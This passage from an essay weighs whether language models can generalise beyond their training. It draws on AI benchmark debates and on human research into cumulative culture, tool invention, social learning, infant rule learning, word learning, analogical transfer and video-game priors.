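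Forethought's proposal doesn't fit any row of the table. A new learning algorithm would replace the old system, so it would show that generalisation can come late in the history of AI, but not that it can be added to an existing model.

### A debate from 2024

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post from June 2024, asked whether language models could reason generally, meaning think carefully and step by step, including in novel situations. It also asked whether, if they couldn't, larger models or better scaffolding would solve the problem.

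The models did badly at the ARC puzzles, at scheduling trips and meetings, and at Blocksworld, a planning test in which the solver must rearrange a set of blocks. The author found these failures especially convincing as evidence against the models. The scheduling evidence soon weakened when a reader found many errors in the benchmark, including a meeting problem whose official solution depended on a travel time that the problem never gave.

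One possible explanation was unreliability. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete 15 steps in a row only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). At 99% per step, the figure rises to 86% without any new ability. But unreliability couldn't easily explain the results on a disguised version of Blocksworld, which has the same number of steps but replaces the ordinary words with unrelated ones, so that one object might "feast" another. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam et al., 2024) reports that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the normal puzzles, while no such model solved more than 4.3% of the disguised ones.

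Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), the sequel to the June post, reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the normal puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The sequel treats the second figure as strong evidence that language models can reason in general, and raises the estimated probability that the current architecture, with scaffolding and tools, will become capable of original AI research from 65% to 80%.

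This was a real change, and it came from a later training stage together with more computation at the time of use. However, the disguise still raised the failure rate from 2.2% to 47.2%, a Δ of 45 percentage points in Zhao's equation, even though it changes only the words and not the underlying problem. It's hard to say how much this counts against the model. The June post objected that the substitute words conflict with normal English usage, and most people would probably find the puzzles harder too.

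The author later wrote in *General Reasoning in LLMs* that the question had been "answered to my satisfaction". They were 85% confident that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research, and 80% confident that the models would eventually do most cognitive tasks as well as most people, provided progress didn't run into shortages of data or computing power. Part of the evidence was an experiment in which models did scientific research, though unreliably, in small invented domains. This experiment is more relevant than block puzzles, but such domains are still far from most cognitive work.

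### Repairs without end

Critics worry that developers are adding answers and calling it generalisation. Chollet writes in his textbook that ChatGPT, in its first months, would answer that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The trick question about one kilo of each had appeared many times in its training data. Developers fixed that prompt, but Chollet says small changes to such prompts could bring the failure back. He says more than 25,000 people work full time on failures of this kind, and describes them as playing "whack-a-mole". Some of his claims about what models can't do are now out of date, but the improvements in newer models don't show whether repairs fix the underlying problem. The DeepLearning.AI letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* also describes improvements to models' knowledge as more piecemeal than most people realise.

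Self-driving cars are the usual warning against this argument. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had led Tesla's work on autonomous driving, said that they were still nowhere near done. Few were in service, and he said that remote staff were more involved than people might assume when they see an empty driver's seat. Years of fixing failures have produced cars that can drive, but they may still rely partly on remote staff to handle unusual situations.

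Whether repairs can be enough depends on how often rare situations occur. Suppose there are a million kinds of situation, developers repair the most common ones first, and each repair fixes only one kind. If the frequency of the kth most common kind is proportional to 1/k, then 1,000 repairs cover 52% of the situations that occur, 10,000 cover 68% and 100,000 cover 84%. Each further 16 percentage points requires ten times as many repairs in total. If the frequency is proportional to 1/k² instead, the first 1,000 repairs miss only about one situation in 1,600. Nobody knows which pattern fits most jobs better, and it surely varies between them.

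One reply is that fixing one failure may also fix many that nobody looked at, in which case the model has learned something general. The useful measurement is therefore the failure rate on problems that developers haven't tried to fix. Confident claims that language models will never manage a particular task have also proved wrong before. According to the June 2024 post, some people in the field argued as recently as 2020 that no pure language model would ever reliably complete "Three plus five equals".

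*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes too far in the other direction when it claims that language models have made no progress at all on generalisation or data efficiency. The results on disguised Blocksworld are hard to reconcile with that claim. But the essay has a point that if the remedy depends on basic research, nobody can say when it will arrive.

### Choosing what to learn

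A deeper objection is that generalisation affects what a system learns as well as the answers it gives. A learner with a poor bias can pick up the wrong regularity from its examples, as the language models that used negation as a sign of contradiction did, and everything it learns afterwards could build on that mistake. If good generalisation means picking the right regularities, a system would need it while learning, and adding it later might mean relearning a great deal.

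Benson-Tilsen's argument about sample efficiency supports the same conclusion. He mainly argues that when a model succeeds only after training on so much data, its success is weak evidence that it has the algorithms which let people both learn quickly and come up with new ideas, whereas people usually take poor sample efficiency to mean that a model will need more data. In his view, one can't assume that today's models lack only a final piece. He says he would be very surprised if a model trained on a thousandth of the human-written data soon matched current ones on language tasks.

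Another LessWrong commenter compared the problem to making an aeroplane fly in space, which would need so many changes that the result would not be much like an aeroplane. Someone replied that a person learning a new board game is also outside their training distribution, yet mostly recombines what they know. The commenter thought Claude could handle an invented mixture of chess, go and similar games, and that a better test would be moving from ordinary board games to *Baba Is You*, a video game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Old knowledge still helps in that game, but only if the player adapts it correctly.

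The wider objection has two replies. First, later training changes the same weights as pretraining, so a bad early habit need not be permanent, although changing it could be expensive. Second, a flawed system might still help researchers design a better learner, as the commenter who made the aeroplane comparison accepts. That learner could start again from the original data, so researchers would not have to add anything to the old model.

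## Do people make their generalisations or take them from others?

If people mostly borrow their generalisations, comparing a language model with an educated adult means comparing it with the thousands of people whose ideas that adult has absorbed. The main support for this claim about borrowing comes from research on culture, but much of that research is about copying techniques, and someone can copy a technique without learning a rule that applies to anything else.

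### Techniques that no one person invented

Cumulative culture is the build-up of knowledge and skill over generations. People copy their elders, occasionally improve on what they copy, and pass on the improved version, until the result is something no individual could have invented. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich, the anthropologist behind the general-data view, argues that this process explains human success better than individual intelligence does. He had made much the same case with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in *The cultural niche* (2011). The rival view, the cognitive niche hypothesis, is that natural selection made people good at causal reasoning, and that they used it to invent what they needed to live in new environments.

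Henrich's best-known evidence is about stranded explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed two ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and all 129 men died. Inuit families had lived around the island for centuries, with snow houses, caribou-skin clothes and seal harpoons. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and went on to complete the passage.

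In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers began gathering and grinding it themselves. They probably skipped steps that make nardoo safe, because both wasted away while eating plenty of it. Their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha and survived.

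Stories like these can exaggerate the point. King William Island could hardly have fed more than a hundred extra men, however well they hunted, and Franklin's crew had a couple of years to learn what the Inuit had learned over centuries. But the stories show that capable adults with every reason to find a solution can fail to find one their neighbours know.

Reasoning from one's own experience can even make things worse. Bitter cassava, a staple root crop in the Amazon, releases cyanide. Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but enough poison remains to do damage over years. A cook who judged each step by its visible results would probably drop some of them, so she does better to copy the whole procedure.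 The copied recipe works for later batches of cassava, but it doesn't tell her how to prepare any other plant.

A laboratory experiment from 2019 shows how a technique can improve while understanding does not. Researchers including Boyd gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on the position of the wheel's centre of mass. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and results of the last two. Average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. The students also predicted which wheel would be faster in each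 of ten pairs. Their average score was 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next student. The wheels got faster at about the same rate, and students' understanding again barely changed. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about how far the weights should be from the axle understood that factor better and the centre of mass worse. They mainly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced one would do.

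The experiment supports the idea that people are poor at creating rules, at least about wheels and in five attempts. It doesn't support the idea that they make up for this by borrowing rules, since the borrowed theories didn't produce faster wheels. Copying good settings did help the students. They also favoured positions for the centre of mass that either balanced the wheel or helped it to start, so they already knew something useful about how things roll. The researchers couldn't tell whether this knowledge came from evolution, experience or school.

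### Inventing a tool and copying one

Young children can learn many solutions that they would be unlikely to find on their own. *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* gives the example of tying shoelaces. A child may have all the finger skills needed and still not do it without instruction or repeated close observation.

The standard test of this difference is the hook task, which psychologists adapted from research on birds. A child has to get a prize out of a small bucket at the bottom of a clear tube, using a straight pipe cleaner. The child can do this by bending one end into a hook and lifting the bucket out. In *Making tools isn’t child’s play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011), four- to seven-year-olds chose the hook when offered a choice of tools, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make one. Even after exercises showing that the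 material bends and keeps its shape, only about 5% of children under five and half of eight-year-olds succeed, according to *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*. In several studies, however, children easily made the hook after a demonstration, and they almost always went on to use it without instruction.

The hard part for children may be thinking of a hook. A University of Birmingham summary of a 2017 study by Whalley, Cutting and Beck reports that four- to seven-year-olds were significantly more likely to solve the problem if they had first used a ready-made hook, though they still had to work out how to make one. Even children who can invent one tool may not invent a similar one. In *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, 146 children attempted the pipe-cleaner problem and another that required joining pieces of dowel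 into a hook. Twenty solved the first and 33 the second, but only nine solved both.

Young children had only one minute for the pipe-cleaner problem, so failing to think of a hook doesn't show that they can't create anything. In a children's museum, where visitors could use tools and materials freely, four- to seven-year-olds did better than in earlier studies. But the low success rates aren't limited to children who grow up with plenty of ready-made things. Researchers found similar rates among Bushman children in Africa, whose families have more need to make their own tools.

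Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argued that language models should be seen as a cultural technology, a means of passing on what people already know, rather than as intelligent agents. In one of their problems, the goal was to draw a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which goes with a compass but won't help, a round-bottomed teapot, which will, and a stove. Asked which object went best with the usual tool, people gave the expected answer 84.9% of the time and GPT-4 83.3%. Asked which object would do the job, adults were right 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and the older GPT-3.5 58.9%.

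Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that adults and children differed more on the second question than children and GPT-4 did, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems of the same kind, with four options each, and gave them to 100 British adults. GPT-4o did clearly worse than the adults when it had to name an object straight away, but when it evaluated each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one percentage point below them. The models still usually chose a peeler to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, while 80% of people chose a ruler. In a second experiment, with nine options per problem, people scored 79% and GPT-4o, which wasn't told to evaluate each object this time, scored 71%.

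So the models' disadvantage on these problems had largely gone by 2024, though Gjerde and colleagues tested no children. But the problems are not a very good test of invention, because the solution is always on the list, as it was for the children who could pick out a hook but couldn't think of making one. The new scores are therefore compatible with the view that models only recombine borrowed knowledge.

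A more demanding test uses a machine that switches on when certain objects are placed on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one of these objects is enough, while under a conjunctive rule all of them are needed together. In earlier studies, where people only watched, adults tended to assume a disjunctive rule, while preschool children readily accepted a conjunctive one if the evidence supported it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which language models had the same bias as adults.

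Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and language models choose their own tests on a machine with four objects. Under a conjunctive rule, 34 of 51 adults identified both the rule and the objects. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, did so in 22 of 24 trials, and the five other models did so in between 1 and 15. GPT-5's result is impressive, but the 24 trials were six arrangements repeated four times. The adults and models also chose the rule from a list of two at the end, which is easier than thinking of it. The study included no new data from children.

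People in the experiment also learned less from evidence they hadn't gathered themselves. Another group of adults watched recordings of the first group's tests and saw the same results. Under a conjunctive rule, only 45% of them identified the right objects, against 69% of those who had run the tests. A third group planned their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% identified the right objects. It is apparently much harder to draw a conclusion from another person's experiments than to copy a finished tool.

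### Why copying pays

If everyone only copied, there would soon be nothing new to copy. Theorists therefore expected successful learners to mix copying with trial and error. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) tested this with a computer tournament with a €10,000 first prize.

The simulated world contained 100 behaviours, each with a payoff that changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could try an unknown behaviour at random, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. Each agent had a one in 50 chance of dying per round, and agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring. Observing could return the wrong behaviour or the wrong payoff, and in the first stage it added nothing to the agent's repertoire 53% of the time.

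People entered 104 strategies in a tournament, and the top two learned almost entirely by observing others. When the organisers reprogrammed the winner to learn only by trying new behaviours, it came last among the finalists.

Copying did well because other agents had already done some of the selecting. An agent that knows several behaviours normally uses the best one, so that is the one an observer sees. The payoffs followed an exponential distribution, so if a random new behaviour is worth 1 on average, the better of two is worth 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3.

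The tournament left out generalisation, however. The payoffs were independent, so an agent could not use what it learned about one behaviour to predict the payoff of another. With no rules to discover, the only alternative to copying was blind trial and error. The result explains why copying beats guessing, but doesn't show whether it also beats working something out.

People seem to copy less than the winning strategies did. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* says that several research groups have found that people in experiments copy less than would be best for them. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 225 people took a 100-question quiz in which they could copy answers from others. Sixty-eight never copied, and only 19 copied on more than half the questions, although people who copied more scored higher in two of the conditions.

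This is weaker evidence against the borrowing claim than it looks, because the experiments measure copying only during a single session. The participants had learned the language of the questions, and presumably most of the facts they relied on, from other people long before. Someone who refuses to copy an answer may still be applying a rule they learned from someone else.

### Rules that nobody taught

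The clearest evidence that people can make generalisations comes from infants, who have had little time to take any from others. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable sequences. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sequences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants paid attention for longer to the pattern they had not heard before.

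Familiar sounds couldn't explain this, because all the syllables were new. The infants had apparently picked up something like "the last syllable is the same as the first". In another experiment, Marcus and colleagues compared ABB with AAB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so the infants couldn't have told them apart just by noticing a repetition.

Nobody had taught the infants the pattern, so it counts as a generalisation they made themselves. It is a very simple one, though, and evolution may have given them the idea of sameness, in which case they only had to notice where it applied.

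A larger example comes from Nicaragua, which had no established sign language until deaf children began to meet in a new school in Managua in the late 1970s. Their gestures developed into a shared language, and each new group of children learned it from the older ones. In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek studied 30 signers who had joined at different times. The signers described a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep street.

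Hearing Spanish speakers who gestured as they told the story showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and the earliest signers mostly did the same. Signers who had joined later, as young children, usually made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. This sequence looks less like the event, but it makes compositional generalisation possible because signers can combine each sign with others, for example to describe something rolling without going down.

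The later children did not simply copy this from the older signers, who separated the movements much less often. But the older signers did sometimes separate them, so the children may have taken an occasional pattern and made it regular. The change also took a whole community years, and nobody can say how much any one child contributed.

There are smaller examples in ordinary speech. *Where innovations flourish*, a review of innovation among hunter-gatherers and children, mentions two- and three-year-olds who say "I can button it" when they mean that they can turn something on. The child has borrowed the word "button" and the habit of turning nouns into verbs, but has probably never heard anybody combine them in this way. The review also cites experiments in which five-year-olds did better than older children and adults at problems that required an unusual use of an object or an unusual causal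 rule. That would be hard to explain if people simply became more capable as they borrowed more. As with the wheel theories, what people already know can narrow what they try.

### Generalising in order to borrow

The Nicaraguan children changed what they learned from others. Even a learner who ends up with the same concept as the teacher doesn't simply receive it from the teacher.

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal" or "undetached rabbit parts", which are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing at more rabbits won't help the linguist tell "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit parts". Examples of a rule can be ambiguous in the same way. Ludwig Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to add two, continues correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004 and 1,008,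 which is consistent with everything the teacher had shown him.

A learner gets a sound or a sentence from another person, together with some cases, but must still form a concept that covers all the other cases. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that people take their generalisations from others, because they can do so only if they can already generalise.

In 2007 Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum worked out how someone might learn a word from a few examples, using the same approach as the theory of concept learning in which a few numbers pointed to powers of two. Suppose a child knows 80 animals, of which 20 are dogs, of which 5 are dalmatians. An adult points to a dalmatian and says "fep". Before this, the child thinks that a new word used in this way has a 10% chance of meaning "dalmatian", an 80% chance of meaning "dog" and a 10% chance of meaning "animal", because everyday words are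 usually about as general as "dog". If the adult picks examples at random from the things the word covers, the probability of each meaning after n examples is proportional to

initial probability × (1 / number of things the word would cover)ⁿ

provided that the meaning covers all the examples. Otherwise it is zero.

| Examples of a "fep" | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dalmatian | 32.7% | 65.3% | 2.0% |
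| Three dalmatians | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.02% |
| A dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A child who hears one dalmatian called a "fep" should guess that the word means "dog". After the child hears three dalmatians called "feps", "dalmatian" is much more likely, since it would be an odd coincidence if three dogs picked at random were all dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum found that both adults and preschool children narrowed their guesses this way.

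The calculation needs so few examples because it starts with three sensible candidates. "Undetached dalmatian parts" fits every example as well as "dalmatian", so seeing more dalmatians would never make it less likely relative to "dalmatian". If the child never considers it, that is because of an inductive bias, as with the lamp and its three switches.

A defender of the borrowing claim can accept all this and reply that learning a concept still takes far less work than inventing one. The teacher already knows that the concept is useful, can choose helpful examples, and can correct mistakes. Even a hint about what kind of rule to look for can save a great deal of work. Suppose the machine in Samiei and colleagues' experiment had ten objects instead of four. There would be 1,024 combinations to put on it, and a learner with no idea what kind of rule to expect would have to test them all. A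 learner who knew that some set of objects worked either together or singly would have 2,048 pairs of set and rule to consider, but could find the right one in 11 tests if each test eliminated half of the remaining pairs.

The reply seems right, and it fits what happened in the hook task. But people still have to generalise a great deal to learn the concepts they borrow. Children learn thousands of words, often from a handful of examples each, and mostly arrive at the meanings that adults have in mind. Language models also borrow concepts from people, but they need vastly more text to do it. So if human concepts are mostly borrowed, people look less impressive as inventors, but their ability to learn from very few examples is just as impressive. Experiments on transfer also show that people who have borrowed a rule don't always use it where it applies.

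### How often people create and how much it matters

Creating generalisations could be rare and still be indispensable. If one person works out a rule and 999 others learn it from her, all 999 depend on her having worked it out. So a count of borrowed and created ideas is weak evidence of how much creating them matters.

In online programming contests where entrants can see and reuse each other's code, most of the code in a typical entry is copied. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that every entry after the first in each contest contained at least one line from an earlier one, and only 3.8% of entries consisted of at least half new lines. Half of all entries were very similar to the one in the lead. But every copied line was new when someone first submitted it, so the copying depended on entrants who wrote new code.

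The social-learning tournament shows the same dependence more exactly. The strategies that did best in competition tended to give low average payoffs when every agent used them. Rendell and colleagues describe the heavy copiers as parasitic because they relied on other agents' discoveries. In a population made up only of copiers, new behaviours could enter only through copying mistakes. Once the organisers removed these mistakes, such populations could no longer keep their payoffs high, although the winning strategy still came first when innovators were present.

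In *Why Do Children Lack Flexibility When Making Tools?*, Cutting argues that cumulative culture needs both rigidity and flexibility, because people must copy a technique faithfully for it to survive and depart from what they learned for it to improve. Henrich would agree that somebody has to supply the improvements, but he thinks invention is largely collective. In his view, large, well-connected groups invent more because they contain more people who can make lucky mistakes or combine ideas from different sources, so no individual needs to create very much.

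That describes the wheel chains well, since small changes added up to a fast wheel. It seems to fit less well when inherited concepts are themselves the obstacle. A student with a theory about only one of the two factors could keep improving balanced wheels without ever learning why an unbalanced one might be faster. Somebody had to try a wheel that the theory gave no reason to try, and then recognise what the result meant.

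## How far people carry learning to new problems

Someone who expects language models to generalise better later can point out that people also do badly outside the domains they know, which was the second premise of the argument. Psychologists have gathered evidence about this for more than a century, mostly by teaching people one task and testing them on another. They distinguish near transfer, an improvement on tasks similar to the practised one, from far transfer, an improvement on dissimilar tasks. According to *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?*, a dissimilar task may differ from the practised one in structure or in surface features. This distinction matters because problems that look nothing alike can have the same solution.

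### A fortress and a tumour

The best-known experiments on this use a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution, which few people think of unaided, is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

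In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time.

In one experiment, the instructions said that the story might help with the tumour problem. Of the 47 students who read it, 76% gave at least part of the solution, compared with 8% of the 50 who read no story. Another 45 students read about a general who divides his army in the same way, but to hold an impressive parade. This story used the same solution for a different problem, and 49% of the students who read it succeeded.

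Gick and Holyoak then tested whether students would see the connection for themselves. They presented the fortress story as part of a memory test, between two irrelevant stories, and gave the tumour problem afterwards. When told that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students solved the problem. Only three of the 15 students who got no hint solved it, and two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference. In a further experiment with no irrelevant stories, 43% of students found the solution before the hint and 76% had found it by the end.

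Typically, about 10% of people solve the problem without the story, 30% solve it with the story, and a further 50% solve it after a hint (Pedone, 2001). Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that people have to notice the analogy and apply it to succeed before the hint, but only have to apply it afterwards. Leaving out the 10% who would have succeeded anyway, Pedone's figures imply that the story helps 20% of people without a hint and 70% with one. So only about two in seven of those who can apply the story notice that it's relevant without a hint.

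It is impressive that most people needed only one story to solve a problem in a different field. But the hint left them with at most three stories to consider, whereas in ordinary life a person has thousands of memories and nobody to say which one matters. The experiments may also exaggerate how often people miss useful analogies, since students may reasonably assume that a memory test has nothing to do with the puzzle that follows. The difference between noticing an analogy and applying it is also relevant to the remark that language models can solve novel problems if the user lays the groundwork. The user may be noticing the analogy for the model, although people benefit from that kind of help too.

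The story also made students less likely to suggest other kinds of solution. Among students who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who read about the fortress. Like the students who inherited a theory of the wheel, the fortress readers seem to have explored less because they already had an idea.

Teaching can make transfer more likely. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) write that the best-established method is to have learners compare two analogous examples, which makes the relations shared by the examples easier to see. People who study one case at a time may remember each case without extracting a rule from it.

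### Ten hours of memory exercises

Other researchers have tried to improve working memory, an ability that many tasks need. It is the capacity to hold information in mind briefly and use it. People with good working memory also tend to reason well, so it seemed possible that exercising it would improve reasoning.

Learning mostly doesn't carry over to new problems. *Working memory updating and binding training* (De Simoni and von Bastian, 2018) tested whether training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) or abilities such as reasoning (far transfer), and found evidence against both. The review *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization* (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) cites this study as a case where people improved greatly on the task they practised but did no better on very similar ones.

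The wider literature gives slightly more support for near transfer. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 studies by Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme. On tasks identical or very similar to the trained ones, training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to take an average person past 79% of an untrained group. On other working memory tasks the gain was about 0.3, enough to pass 62%. On tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic, it was below 0.1, which is close to zero. Training can therefore help with similar tasks, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the tasks become less alike. General cognitive training doesn't appear to help athletes, according to *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*.

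Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, trace the usual explanation of transfer to Edward Thorndike, who argued in the early twentieth century that it depends on the elements two tasks have in common. They point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because two tasks are equally similar whichever is trained first, but in some studies training on one helped with the other more than the reverse.

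These results are weaker evidence against human generalisation than they first appear. The training typically lasted around ten hours, and people may have learned only tricks for one exercise. Thalmann and Schulz propose that learning transfers when both tasks can use the same mental representation. Someone who has learned musical notes for the flute can use them at the piano. Similarly, a pupil who learns percentages can use them for prices, interest rates and election results. The training studies are good evidence that memory exercises don't make people cleverer in general, but we can learn little from them about how widely people can apply a concept they have learned.

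### A preference for simple rules

Thalmann and Schulz collect the evidence on both sides:

| Area of research | Evidence that people generalise well | Evidence that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects | How alike two objects seem predicts whether people treat them as the same | – |
| Learning categories | People classify new items with above-chance accuracy | They prefer rules even where rules work badly |
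| Learning functions and rewards | People make above-chance predictions, both between and beyond the values they have seen | They replace complicated functions with simple ones |
| Memory and language | People apply abstract patterns to new words and sequences | – |
| Cognitive training | – | Large gains on trained tasks don't transfer |

Some of the evidence that people carry learning to new problems is weak, since a person can do better than chance and still be wrong much of the time. The evidence against this is more interesting because the mistakes follow a pattern.

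In a 2014 study, Ben Vermaercke and colleagues taught people and rats to sort items into two categories. In one version of the task, a single feature determined the category. In another, it depended on two features together, and no simple rule was enough. After sufficient training, both species learned both versions equally well. On new items, the rats did about as well in the second version as in the first, but people did much worse in the second. The researchers concluded that the rats had judged new items by their similarity to old ones.

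A made-up example shows why a simple rule can be tempting. Suppose that items have a width and a height, each from 1 to 5, and belong to category A if the two numbers add up to more than 6 and to category B if they add up to less. Excluding the five combinations that add up to exactly 6 leaves 20 items. A person who ignores height, calls widths of 4 and 5 "A" and widths of 1 and 2 "B", and guesses when the width is 3 will be right about 16 times out of 20. That may be enough to discourage them from looking for a better rule. They can memorise the exceptions they see in training, but this won't help with exceptions that first appear in the test.

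People learn straight-line relationships faster than quadratic ones, and often approximate a quadratic relationship with a straight line. Unlike the learner that fitted a line to y = x² because it could represent nothing else, people can represent curves, but they make the same kind of error because they prefer simple rules. This preference is probably useful on the whole, since many real patterns are simple. It becomes a handicap when the true rule is complicated, and Thalmann and Schulz think that people may then need thousands of examples with feedback before they generalise well. They also report that people find it hard to stop attending to a feature that no longer matters.

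### Adding two patterns together

People can also generalise well beyond their examples. In one experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, people learned to categorise sets of three bars by whether their lengths increased steadily. They then applied the same rule to circles that differed in brightness, so they must have learned something about order as well as length.

Jagadish, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested compositional generalisation. Participants pressed keys to earn rewards. They learned one pattern in which the rewards followed a straight line across the keys and another in which they rose and fell periodically. They then did a task whose rewards were the sum of the two patterns. Although they had never practised the combination, they did well on the first trial.

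With five keys, for instance, the straight-line rewards might be 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the periodic ones 0, 5, 0, 5 and 0. The sums are 2, 9, 6, 13 and 10. The fifth key was best in the straight-line task, but the fourth is best now, and a person can work this out without trying any of them. People who do so have handled a new combination successfully. But adults learned long ago that quantities can be added, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people could invent a way of combining patterns that nobody had taught them.

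### A video game without familiar cues

Many people can play an unfamiliar video game within minutes, without instructions. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) asked how much of this skill depends on what players already know.

Researchers built a game in which a small figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, pick up a key and reach a door. Nobody told the players any of this. They then made versions with the same layout and shortest route, but with some of the familiar cues missing or misleading. A different group of 120 people played each version.

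| Change to the game | Average time in minutes | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| A background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins that kill and a ladder that looks like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
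| The confusing background, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to nearly three minutes.

The players' routes help explain the delays. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual cues hidden, players wandered almost at random and visited nine times as many positions as in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because the time limit was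 30 minutes and struggling players were presumably more likely to quit.

The altered games may simply have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues tested a smaller game on a program that learned by trial and error and started with no information about keys or ladders. Hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys or using a confusing background made no significant difference to the program, but it needed almost twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the program's type of neural network, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the check less conclusive for that version of the game.

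Prior knowledge isn't always an advantage. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The game experiments show that much of people's speed comes from knowledge they already have. In Chollet's terms, a player who finishes in two minutes has little experience of the game but many priors, so the quick finish isn't by itself a sign of efficient learning. It's much harder to say where the priors come from.

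Dubey and colleagues note that babies expect objects to move as connected wholes by two months, and group things by similarity at three to five months. Children learn to recognise particular objects quickly, or to tell a safe step from a cliff, only at about 18 months or later. The researchers think the earliest knowledge also matters most in the game, because players took longest when they couldn't pick out objects or rely on similarity.

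This ranking is less secure than it looks, because the two versions that hid objects and similarity had each already lost another cue. The order also depends on whether one counts minutes or proportions. Replacing objects with plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and adding decoys to the blocks added another 3.4, so the decoys slowed people more in minutes. But the blocks had the larger proportional effect, multiplying the original time by 2.4, while the decoys multiplied the new time by 1.8.

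Even a correct ranking wouldn't separate the effects of evolution from those of experience. A two-month-old's idea of an object may be innate, or the infant may have learned it by looking at things for two months. Evolution or experience could also explain why people expect things to fall downwards. Culture clearly supplies some other knowledge, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors or that games have goals. An experiment on adults measures the combined effect of all three, and separating them would require players who had grown up without ladders, locks or video games.

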